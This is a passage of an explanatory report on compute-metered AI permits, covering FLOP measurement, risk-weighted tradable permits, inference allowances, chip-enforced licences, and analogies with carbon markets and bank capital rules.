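# Verifying compute-metered AI permits through attestation, independent evaluation and insurance

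## What is a compute-metered AI permit, and what would have to be verified?

A compute-metered AI permit would let a company use a stated amount of computing power to build or run AI systems, and a meter would count the company's actual use against that amount. This is a form of compute governance, which regulates AI through the chips and data centres it runs on. No government is known to issue such a permit. Different writers have proposed the permit, the meters, the cryptographic checks, the safety tests and the use of insurance, often for different purposes. No published scheme appears to combine them all, so any description of a complete system has to be pieced together from separate proposals.

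### Compute and how to count it

"Compute" means computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in a format that can hold fractions. The number of FLOP measures how much computation is done, and FLOP per second measures how fast. Regulators use both. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) distinguishes the work a customer has done over a period, in FLOP, from the computing power available to that customer at a given moment. A compute-metered permit requires a measurement of the work done.

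The same paper gives a formula that a cloud company could apply to each customer:

FLOP used = peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, keeps them at 40% of peak and runs them for 30 days. The total is about 10²⁵ FLOP. (The figures are invented, but the answer is a useful size to remember.)

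Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. In training, a model learns from large amounts of data, which takes more compute than any other single job in developing or running it. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. One inference takes very little compute compared with a training run, but popular products perform enormous numbers of them, and Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that inference already took most AI compute. The split is different at the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference, and that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A permit that covered only the big, named training runs would therefore leave most of such a developer's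 compute unmetered.

### A permit compared with a reporting threshold

Existing laws that refer to compute mostly use it as a threshold that triggers duties. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 52* then requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer doesn't need permission to cross the threshold, and compute used beyond it doesn't count against an allowance. The United States had a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations under Executive Order 14110, until a later order revoked it in January 2025.

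A licence goes further by making permission a condition of training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight be authorised to train potentially risky frontier systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes an arrangement in which developers give notice before a large training run and the cloud company checks that notice before giving them access to the machines.

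A metered permit adds a compute allowance that runs out. Christoph describes the idea most clearly in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would need tradable permits denominated in compute units. Independent evaluations would inform a risk multiplier, which would raise or lower the number of permit units a developer must surrender for each unit of compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar limit in hardware. Each chip would carry a finite FLOP budget, and once the budget ran out, its users would have to ask an outside authority for a new licence. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reports a related proposal by Larsen and colleagues to auction permits to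 build compute, which would charge for capacity rather than use.

A compute-metered permit requires better measurement than existing laws provide, because it gives developers more reason to understate their compute. A developer subject to a threshold gains from understating mainly when its true figure is just above the line, whereas a permit makes every FLOP cost something, so understating is worthwhile at any scale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, American and British approaches all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

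### Why regulators look at compute

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues made the general case for governing AI through computing power, and much of the later work builds on it. Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to count. A large training cluster holds tens of thousands of chips, draws tens of megawatts and sits in a building that needed planning permission and a power connection. Whoever holds the chips can deny others access to them. The supply chain is also narrow. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies.

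Ownership of AI chips is concentrated and has become more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Use is more dispersed, and Epoch AI estimates that the top developers combined probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. A regulator could therefore reach most chips through a few owners, but those owners serve a great many customers.

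Detection is weaker than the early papers suggest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Smaller known firms own some of the rest, but at least hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for some 10,000 chips of the H100 class (a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip), but may miss smaller ones. The cluster in the example above was about that size and reached the EU threshold in a month, and half as many chips could reach it in two months.

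Another objection is that compute should not decide permission at all. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts that training compute is easy to measure and a sensible trigger for closer scrutiny, but calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk, further removed from harm than a model's capabilities are. It concludes that compute thresholds should not set the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. A compute-metered permit uses compute in more or less this way. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm", and his risk multiplier is the natural reply, because it allows different charges for two runs of equal size. But this works only if evaluators can tell a safer system from a more dangerous one. If they cannot, the multiplier doesn't reflect risk, and the permit in effect charges for compute alone. The multiplier also cannot address a small specialised model with dangerous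 abilities that never needed enough compute to come under the scheme.

### Six parties and what each of them knows

The developer, the company that trains or runs the AI system, knows the most about what it trained, on which data, by which methods and with what security. According to Sastry and colleagues, before the 2023 executive order the American government typically learned of an advanced model only when its developer announced it.

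The compute provider, the cloud company or data-centre operator whose chips do the work, observes the job from outside. Ansari lists what its systems already collect for commercial reasons, including chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw. For this reason, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, want such firms to have legal record-keeping duties. Their records are useful because the provider has its own interest in billing correctly, but that interest disappears when the provider and the developer are the same firm. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, according to Epoch AI, but Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own vast numbers of chips, so their invoices are internal documents.

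A regulator is the obvious party to add up usage across compute providers, because no single cloud company can do so and a developer could try to hide a large run by splitting it among several. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests that compute audits would need a platform on which cloud companies share information. The regulator could still learn little from a complete total about what the computing was for.

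An independent evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its systems or checks its safeguards, knows the test questions and how the system did on them. An insurer knows what losses it has agreed to cover and, after some years, what its customers have claimed. The purchaser knows what the system will be used for. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives the example of an employer that might use one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, where only the screening may warrant an independent evaluation. Nobody earlier in the supply chain can know which use a given customer intends.

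Regulators, insurers and purchasers are all relying parties: they act on evidence that somebody else produced.

### The chain of claims

Put together, a permit would rest on six claims, and the later ones lean on the earlier.

| Claim | Evidence proposed | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute the developer used | Billing records and allocation logs; later, a secure meter on or beside the chip | Compute provider |
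| Which workload used it | Signed certificates from the chips; a partial re-run of the declared work | Compute provider and developer |
| Which model came out | A cryptographic fingerprint of the model, tied to the training record | Developer, with a signature from the hardware |
| How risky the model is | Test results and a review of safeguards | Independent evaluator |
| What the risk costs | A premium, the price of cover | Insurer |
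| Whether an outsider can rely on the answers | Signed reports that state what the tests covered | Evaluator or another accredited body, for the purchaser to judge |

Ansari rates billing data as usable now for metering compute, but counters built into chips for this purpose still need research. One estimate he cites is 18 months to four years of development, followed by four more years before enough chips have them. Even a perfect meter would measure only the amount of compute, not its purpose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses power meters that detect tampering and report a chip's energy use and communication patterns, and notes that they cannot reveal what the chip was computing. The amount also needs a definition. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a training run that its operator might declare as 10²⁵ FLOP although the chips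 performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. The operator could honestly report either figure, so a permit would have to specify which one it charges for.

An attestation is a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of which hardware and software are running. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) explains that a full version would measure the program, its software container and the host machine, and let a remote party check those measurements before trusting the system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) shows how attestations might be connected to the compute meter. The software on a cluster would issue certificates for its work, each stating the amount of computation used. An inspector who knew the cluster's total computation from other evidence could compare it with the sum of the certificates. If the certificates added up to less, some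 work would be unreported, so the developer could make the totals match only by disclosing all of it.

An attestation cannot prove that the content it signs is true. *Position* (2026), a paper on common formats for AI risk documents, separates integrity, which signatures can guarantee, from truthfulness, which needs an outside check. A signature on a test report shows that nobody has altered the report since it was signed, but not that the test was a good one.

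*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures what a model does, from verification, which checks whether claims about the model hold. A permit would need both, because the evaluator's result is a claim that the regulator has to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sees a partial way to do this with existing chips. The developer and the evaluator agree on a piece of code, run it on a secret model and a secret set of tests inside a protected area of the processor, and learn only the final result. The Board doubts that this would withstand every state-level attacker.

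An insurance premium reflects the insurer's judgement of risk. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that insurers have reason to assess risk accurately because they bear the cost when things go wrong. This gives them an advantage over evaluators, who may lose nothing by grading generously. But the incentive extends only to losses that the policy covers, so harm to people with no claim against the policy may not affect the premium.

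Some proposals already combine two of these parts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would block very large training runs without a cryptographic licence. An authority would grant the licence to developers who had passed an audit. Christoph combines permits with evaluations, but he relies on random audits and escalating penalties for enforcement and does not include attestation or insurance.

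When these parts are combined, every piece of evidence must concern the same model, a difficulty that none of the parts has alone. For example, a developer's meter reading, attestation and test results might all describe a model as it stood in March. In April the developer fine-tunes it, which adds little to the meter reading because fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training. In May a hospital buys the April version, with new tools attached, for a purpose the evaluator never considered. The documents are all genuine, but they describe the March model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* holds that a finding should not carry over automatically to a different workflow, user population or consequential use. Under that rule, the hospital would have to ask for a new evaluation, or at least for a reason to think the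 old one still applied.

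## How would permits be issued, charged and traded?

A permit scheme has to specify what one unit allows, how a developer gets units and what happens when the units run out. The published designs differ on these points, largely because they have different purposes. Christoph wants to make risky training runs more expensive. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want AI companies to compute more efficiently, which would save electricity and leave more room for small competitors. Several hardware-security researchers want chips that stop working once their permission is used up, and say little about prices.

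### Risk-weighted permits for large training runs

Christoph models his scheme, which has a cap, tradable units and a risk multiplier, on the European Union's carbon market. The regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and developers would get at least some of their permits through auctions. Stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse would reduce a developer's multiplier.

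Christoph gives no formula, but his description amounts to this:

permits owed = FLOP used × risk multiplier

Christoph also doesn't specify the size of the cap, the range of the multiplier or whether units expire. The World Economic Forum's profile page, *Joel Christoph*, lists tradable compute permits as an example of his research, but a longer paper on the design does not appear to be public.

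The cap limits weighted compute, so the actual compute it allows depends on developers' multipliers, a consequence the article doesn't discuss. With 10²⁷ units issued, developers could run a total of 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP if they all had a multiplier of 0.8, but only about 7 × 10²⁶ if they all had 1.4. Lenient grading would therefore loosen the cap for the whole industry, as well as reducing the number of units a developer needs for the same compute.

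Timing is also a problem, because a regulator would want a developer to hold permits before a large run starts, but evaluators can't test the new model until it exists. The regulator could base a provisional multiplier on the developer's safeguards and previous model, then settle the difference after evaluators test the new one. The developer would learn the full price of its run only after using the compute.

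### Allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi's scheme covers only the inference that companies run for consumers. It excludes training because they fear that a cap on all development would be unrealistic and would hold back research. The scheme would still cover a lot of computing. They estimate that OpenAI's inference uses around 10²⁷ FLOP a year, close to what they think it takes to train a state-of-the-art model.

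Every company above a set level of use would receive a free yearly allowance:

A = O × B × C

A is the company's allowance, expressed as an amount of energy. O is its output, here the number of FLOP it runs. B is a benchmark for how much energy one FLOP should take, the same for every company. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the authority can raise to reward clean electricity or lower to punish last year's violations. (The paper uses power and watts per FLOP, but energy is simpler.) The company can run A/E FLOP, where E is the energy its own machines use per FLOP.

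Suppose a hypothetical company runs 10²⁷ FLOP a year under a benchmark of 1 joule per 10¹² FLOP. With C at 1, it receives an allowance of 10¹⁵ joules. If its machines need only 0.8 joules per 10¹² FLOP, it can run 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or it can stay at 10²⁷ and either sell the unused fifth of its allowance or bank it for a later year. A company whose machines need 1.2 joules per 10¹² FLOP would have to buy allowances, cut back or pay a heavy penalty.

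The paper's main result comes from a small model of one company. The company chooses how many FLOP, x, to run. More FLOP give better performance with diminishing returns, so the model treats poor performance as a loss of 1/xᵏ, where k is a positive number. Each FLOP costs a to run. With no scheme in place, the company does best at:

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

Under the scheme it can also buy or sell permission for one FLOP at price b, and its best choice becomes:

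x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Since b is positive, the second number is always smaller. For example, with k at 1 and both a and b at 0.01, the company goes from 10 units of compute to about 7.1. This holds even for a company with spare allowances, because each FLOP it runs uses up permission it could have sold. The size of the allowance isn't in the formula and affects only whether the company ends up paying or being paid.

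The reduction that Bornstein and Bedi call provable does follow from their assumptions, but it depends mostly on two of them. The first is that the allowance price, b, is fixed externally and stays above zero. In a real market the price depends on scarcity, and if the authority issues more allowances than companies want, b falls to zero and the two formulas become the same.

The other is that the company's allowance is fixed, although under the paper's own rule it depends on O, the FLOP the company runs. For a company exactly as efficient as the benchmark, an extra FLOP this year uses up one FLOP's worth of allowance. If the authority works out O from a two-year average, as the paper says the EU does for its carbon market, the same FLOP earns roughly one FLOP's worth back over the following years, so the charge nearly cancels out. A company more efficient than the benchmark would even gain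 allowances by running more. The theorem therefore shows that a price on FLOP reduces their use, as most economists would expect, but not that this way of handing out allowances would create such a price. The rule does reward using less energy per FLOP. That suits the paper's purpose, but it does little for a regulator worried about what the most efficient company might build.

### Licences that a chip enforces on itself

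Christoph's regulator would find out about an overrun from an audit, perhaps months later. Offline licensing would stop the work instead. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe its parts as a licence, a meter and a throttle, which is whatever slows or stops the chip when no valid licence is present. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) works out a version that its author hopes could reach chips already sold through an update to their firmware, the low-level software built into them. It would go roughly like this:

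1. The regulator writes a licence that states a compute allowance, the identity number of one chip and a serial number, and signs it cryptographically.
2. When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for an unused licence and checks the signature.
3. It rejects the licence if the identity number belongs to another chip, or if the serial number is no higher than that of the last licence it used. This prevents copying and reuse.
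4. It adds the new allowance to its limit and goes on counting its own work.
5. When the count passes the limit, it looks for another licence, and halts if it finds none.

O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent. Its customers buy licences to unlock functions of a processor they already have. A meter on an AI chip could count clock cycles, arithmetic operations, energy or data moved to memory, and the choice affects how closely the charge matches the FLOP actually performed.

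The size of each licence matters as much as its security. A large allowance lets a training run go on for months without interruption, but the regulator can't withdraw it in the meantime. Small allowances need constant renewal. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre sees this need for renewal as an advantage, because if the increments are small enough, a regulator can turn a model off by withholding the next one. The licences could cover inference as well as training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that they could also arrive on physical media, so a data centre wouldn't need to connect its chips to the internet.

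None of this amounts to a market, and a licence written for one chip can't be sold to the owner of another. Combining chip licences with Christoph's permits would require a mechanism that neither proposal contains. Developers could hold their units in accounts at a public registry and trade them there. When a developer wanted to compute, the registry would cancel some of the developer's units and issue chip licences in exchange. The multiplier would apply at that point, so a developer graded 1.4 would get fewer FLOP per unit than one graded 0.8. The two schemes would still not match fully, because the chip counts all its work, including jobs like weather forecasting, while Christoph would charge only for high-stakes runs.

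| | Risk-weighted permits | Inference allowances | Chip licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Make unsafe training more expensive | Save energy, help smaller companies | Stop unapproved computing |
| What uses up the allowance | FLOP in high-stakes training runs, times a multiplier | Energy used for consumer inference | Any metered work on the chip |
| How a developer gets it | Auction, then trade | Free each year, then trade | Approval by a regulator |
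| Can it be sold? | Yes | Yes, or banked | No, once written for a chip |
| At the limit | Buy more or risk a penalty | Buy more or pay a penalty | The chip halts or slows |

### What a good grade would be worth

The figures in this example are invented. A developer plans a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and permits cost $0.20 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. The run needs 200 million lots of 10¹⁸ FLOP, which cost $40 million before any multiplier. A multiplier of 0.8 lowers the bill to $32 million and a multiplier of 1.4 raises it to $56 million, so the difference between the two grades is $24 million.

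The developer should be willing to spend up to $24 million, on this run alone, to move from the worse grade to the better one. It might spend the money on stronger security and more testing, as Christoph hopes. It might also spend some of it on finding a lenient evaluator or training the model to do well in the test, since the better grade is worth the same amount either way.

If the developer rents chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, runs them at 40% of peak and pays $2 an hour for each, the run takes about 139 million chip-hours and costs $278 million. The $24 million difference between the two grades is about 9% of that. A rent increase of 50 cents an hour would add $69 million, nearly three times as much as the bad grade, so the developer would notice the multiplier but would probably worry more about the rent. A tighter cap would change this, because if scarcity raised the permit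 price tenfold, the difference between the same two grades would be $240 million.

The incentive also shrinks with the size of the run. For a developer using 10²⁵ FLOP, the difference between the grades is only $1.2 million, which may not cover a serious evaluation and the safeguards needed to pass it. Evaluating a run one-twentieth the size probably costs more than one-twentieth as much, so a small developer might sensibly accept the bad grade and pay the higher charge. If larger runs are more dangerous, though, their developers should have more at stake.

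### Auctions, free allocation and the price of compute

Who supports the scheme depends heavily on whether developers pay for their first units or get them free. Auctions raise money, some of which Christoph would spend on auditors and test facilities in countries that lack them. Bornstein and Bedi prefer free allocation because they expect companies to move abroad to avoid the cost. They call this "AI leakage", after the "carbon leakage" that worries climate regulators. Free allocation needs a rule for dividing up the units. Under "grandfathering", each company gets a fraction of what it used in the past, so the heaviest users get the most. The benchmark formula above rewards efficiency but also rewards using more.

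Under Plan A, proposed by Larsen and colleagues, the state would auction tradable permits to build compute and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* treats this as equivalent to a tax on capital, and considers it harder to evade than an ordinary tax because the state collects the money before there is any compute to hide. A permit to use compute lacks that advantage, because the chips are already running and their owner could under-report their use at any time.

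A market in compute itself is further along than any market in permits. In May 2026 CME Group (2026), which runs the Chicago futures exchanges, announced a plan with the data firm Silicon Data for compute futures, which are contracts that fix a price now for a later date. In August, CME Group set out two contracts, one for Nvidia's H100 chip and one for its newer B200. Each represents a month's rent and follows an index of hourly rental prices. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, described this as the first public reference price for AI compute. But Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that the contracts would not have approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator, by early October. Nodal Exchange and Compute Desk followed with a rival plan on 3 September, according to *From Nominal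 Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering computing power for trade. Gupta, in *AI compute has a governance problem*, counts three regulated venues with competing products and thinks the rules needed to support them have fallen behind.

An H100 future gives a developer some protection against a rise in rents but, unlike a permit, no legal right to train anything. If a cap is tight, a fall in rents will raise the price of permits, because developers will pay roughly what an extra FLOP is worth to them minus what it costs to run. A developer might therefore save on chips but lose much of the saving on permits, and a future on rents would not protect it against the higher permit price.

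Trading also needs a unit that everyone accepts. In CME's May announcement, Silicon Data's chief executive described compute prices that differ dramatically between suppliers, regions and types of contract. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute Just Like Oil* (2025) notes that simple, interchangeable commodities are easier to trade. An hour on an H100 is not interchangeable with an hour on a B200, which is the reason for CME's two contracts. A permit unit would be easier to standardize, because a regulator can define it. A similar unit is already used in China. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* reports that the company DataCanvas bills customers by the "degree of compute", equal to 312 × 10¹² operations per second for an hour. This is about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, almost exactly the lot size in the example above. However, the unit is a chip's rated speed multiplied by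 time, and chips rarely run at their rated speed.

### Is compute a fair thing to charge for?

Compute is best justified as a first filter, because a regulator can know a training run's size before the model exists but can test the model's capabilities only afterwards. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, recommend using a training-compute threshold to trigger closer scrutiny. Such a threshold would also leave most people unaffected. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argued in 2025 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, each only once or twice a year. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

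Compute needs to be a more accurate measure of risk when it is used to set a permit charge than when it is used to select models for evaluation. Selecting a harmless model wastes some of an evaluator's time, but charging for one takes the developer's money. Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. There are four objections, each to one of these two links.

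**Better algorithms.** Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites researcher Sara Hooker's warning that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. The pace of improvement is uncertain, and the permit cost of a given capability is very sensitive to it. If the compute needed halved every year, the developer in the example, whose base charge was $40 million, could train the same model with the same dangers three years later for $5 million in permits. If it halved every six months, the permits would cost about $600,000.

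Regulators could update the compute thresholds, but they would have to decide in which direction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that its threshold will rise over time so that it still covers only a few frontier systems. Aguirre expects that his limit may have to fall, because smaller runs will become as capable as today's large ones. Each is right for its purpose, since the threshold is meant to follow the frontier and the limit is meant to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI before release, describes the underlying difficulty: "today's frontier models are tomorrow's lightweights." The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that governments measure capability directly and adjust their compute allocation rules accordingly. That might also work for a cap,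 though it would lose some of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

A price on compute would also speed up the efficiency gains that weaken a cap. Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had limited access to the best chips and, in their account, matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost. They regard this as evidence that scarcity produces efficiency, and they want more of it. For Christoph's purpose these gains are a problem, because each one lets a developer build a more capable model under the same cap. Banking permits would make this worse. If the compute needed for a given capability halves each year, a unit saved for three years would allow eight times as much capability, so a permit meant to limit risk should probably expire.

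**Capability added after training.** Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that an AI system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A model might solve a problem in an hour of computation that it could not solve in a minute. Christoph's permit scheme would not charge for that hour. Bornstein and Bedi would count it if a consumer had requested it, but they exempt training and do not address developers' internal use of their own models.

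Chip licences cover inference better, because a chip's meter runs whatever the chip is doing. Aguirre goes further and proposes two hard limits that companies could not pay to exceed, one of 10²⁷ FLOP on all the compute behind a model's output and one of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on how fast a system runs. But covering inference also brings a vast amount of ordinary use into the scheme. A charge on every FLOP would make a company pay for recipe suggestions as well as for research on cyberattacks, unless someone separated the two.

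Where permits apply only above a threshold, developers have a reason to split large training runs to stay below it. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer in the example could save up to $56 million by presenting its run as three smaller ones. Christoph names this among the serious problems his scheme would face. O'Gara and colleagues describe how separate clusters might each train on part of the data and exchange only averaged updates to the model. They expect better methods of decentralised training to make such arrangements easier to set up and harder to detect.

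If every FLOP carries the same charge, starting from the first, a company gains nothing by splitting a run, because three smaller runs cost the same as one large one. O'Gara and colleagues judge licensing less exposed to splitting than methods that try to establish a cluster's size, since each chip needs its own allowance wherever it is. But charging from the first FLOP would cover every university and start-up, so it would no longer be true that the scheme affects only a handful of companies. A regulator could instead apply the threshold to a company's total use over a year. This would remove the gain from splitting a run, but a company could still benefit by dividing itself into several companies.

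**Regulating companies.** The Carnegie Endowment concludes that it would be better to regulate the companies that develop AI models than the individual models. Developers now combine several models in one product, and the characteristics that trigger regulation go out of date and are hard to revise.

Permits can answer much of this objection, because a registry account would belong to a company anyway, and Bornstein and Bedi already give their allowances to companies. The multiplier is harder to apply to a whole company. A single grade would have to rest on the company's general safeguards, such as how well it protects its models from theft. This grade would be easier to keep up to date than one for each model, but the company would pay the same rate for a narrow model that predicts protein structures as for a general one that can break into computer networks. A company grade with a surcharge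 for particular models seems workable, though nobody appears to have designed one.

Together, the objections are stronger against pricing compute than against using it as a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives compute, capability and risk thresholds separate roles and says that they can't replace one another. A permit that charges for compute is consistent with this only if the multiplier determines most of the charge.

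### How far the carbon and banking comparisons go

Christoph's main evidence that such a market can work is Europe's emissions market. After it opened in 2005, regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and by his account the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. He doesn't say how much of the fall was due to the market rather than cheaper renewable energy or changes in industry, so the figure is better evidence that the scheme survived its early failure than of how well it worked.

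The same failure would be easier to repeat with compute. A regulator has to forecast demand to set a cap in advance. O'Gara and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the past decade. A regulator who expected fourfold growth to continue would plan for 64 times as much compute after three years. If compute grew only threefold a year, demand would reach 27 times the starting level, and the permits would be nearly worthless. A tax on each FLOP would avoid this because the government would set the price instead of the quantity, but it would not cap total compute.

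A deeper difference from carbon permits is that trading compute permits can increase the total risk. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so the climate is no worse off when one factory sells a permit to another. Compute is only an input, so the risk also depends on how a developer uses it. If a cautious developer sells its permits to a reckless one, the risk goes up even though the total number of FLOP stays the same. Christoph says that trading directs scarce compute to its highest-value uses, but the highest bidder is whoever expects the most profit, and that could be the developer that has spent least on safety.

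The multiplier is meant to correct for this, and it works like an exchange rate. If a developer graded 0.8 sells the units it would have needed for 10²⁶ FLOP, a buyer graded 1.4 can run only about 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with them. Carbon markets similarly convert other greenhouse gases into equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide, but physicists can measure how much heat each gas traps. Nobody has a comparable measurement showing that the buyer's FLOP are 1.75 times as dangerous as the seller's.

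Even with perfect exchange rates, a cap on total compute wouldn't prevent one rich developer from buying most of the permits and using them all on one model. Greenhouse gases do harm by accumulating, so the harm depends on the total. With AI, a single very large run might produce a dangerous capability that no number of smaller runs would. Aguirre's limit on the compute behind any single model would prevent such a run, and a permit market aimed at catastrophic risk would probably need both that kind of limit and a cap.

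Bank regulation offers a closer parallel, at least for the multiplier. Under the international Basel rules, supervisors weight each of a bank's assets by its risk, and the bank must hold more capital against the riskier ones. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, builds an equivalent for AI systems that developers use internally:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect if it went wrong, on a similar scale. For example, suppose two invented models were each trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The first works with little supervision and is connected to many systems, so it has an A of 0.9 and an R of 0.5 and scores 9 × 10²⁵. The second has an A of 0.2 and an R of 0.1 and scores 4 ×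 10²⁴. Their scores differ by a factor of more than twenty despite equal compute, whereas the multipliers in the permit example, which range from 0.8 to 1.4, differ by less than a factor of two. If Mehta's weights are roughly right, that range is much too narrow.

The multiplier in his formula can also mislead. A powerful model with no outside connections scores near zero because its reach is near zero, even though someone could connect it at any time. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value of R for very capable models and requires a new score whenever a model's reach changes. He treats all these numbers as estimates and notes that bank supervisors do the same with theirs. A risk-weighted permit would need similar protections, especially rescoring, because it would charge once, for training, while the model's uses keep changing.

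The banking comparison fails because permit payments don't absorb losses. A bank keeps its capital and draws on it when loans go bad. In Mehta's version, a high score also leads directly to protective measures such as more testing, tighter isolation of the model and slower deployment. By contrast, a developer with a bad multiplier pays the government or another developer and may then carry on as before. A closer match to bank capital is the deposit that Bornstein and Bedi mention among other market methods. The developer would pay it in advance and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. The money would at least be there if something went wrong, although a deposit small enough for a company to afford would not cover a catastrophe.

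## How accurately can the compute used be counted?

A regulator could get a compute figure by five main methods: the developer's own calculation, the compute provider's billing records, power and network measurements, counters inside the chips, or a secure meter. Methods later in this list need more access to the machines. Estimates for a single training run can differ by a factor of two or more even when everyone is honest, because the methods count different things.

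### The developer's own calculation

A developer can estimate the compute in a training run from the design of the model, before renting any chips. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) uses the common approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to correct the parameters takes about four more per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the size of the run in the permit example. Tokens are counted each time the developer trains the model on them.

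The formula leaves out the calculations that chips repeat to save memory. Mainly for this reason, the training runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) took about 8.32 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. At that rate, the example run would use 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the permits would cost about $55 million instead of $40 million. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) notes that its formula-based totals are useful for comparing methods but don't exactly measure what the hardware executed.

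The EU already accepts estimates of this kind. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, developers may calculate training compute from the model's architecture or from their hardware use, as long as the result is within a 30% margin of error. Since 8.32 is 39% higher than 6, the choice of which operations to count can change the estimate by more than the permitted error.

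The developer supplies every number in the formula and could falsify any of them. To check them, the regulator would need to see the size of the model and of its training data, which many developers treat as trade secrets.

### Billing records

The compute provider can apply the utilisation formula given earlier to the chips it rented out, with the hours on the bill converted to seconds:

FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

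*It's All Training* (2026), a paper on a small language-model project, gives an H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision as 989.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the example run's 139 million chip-hours come to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

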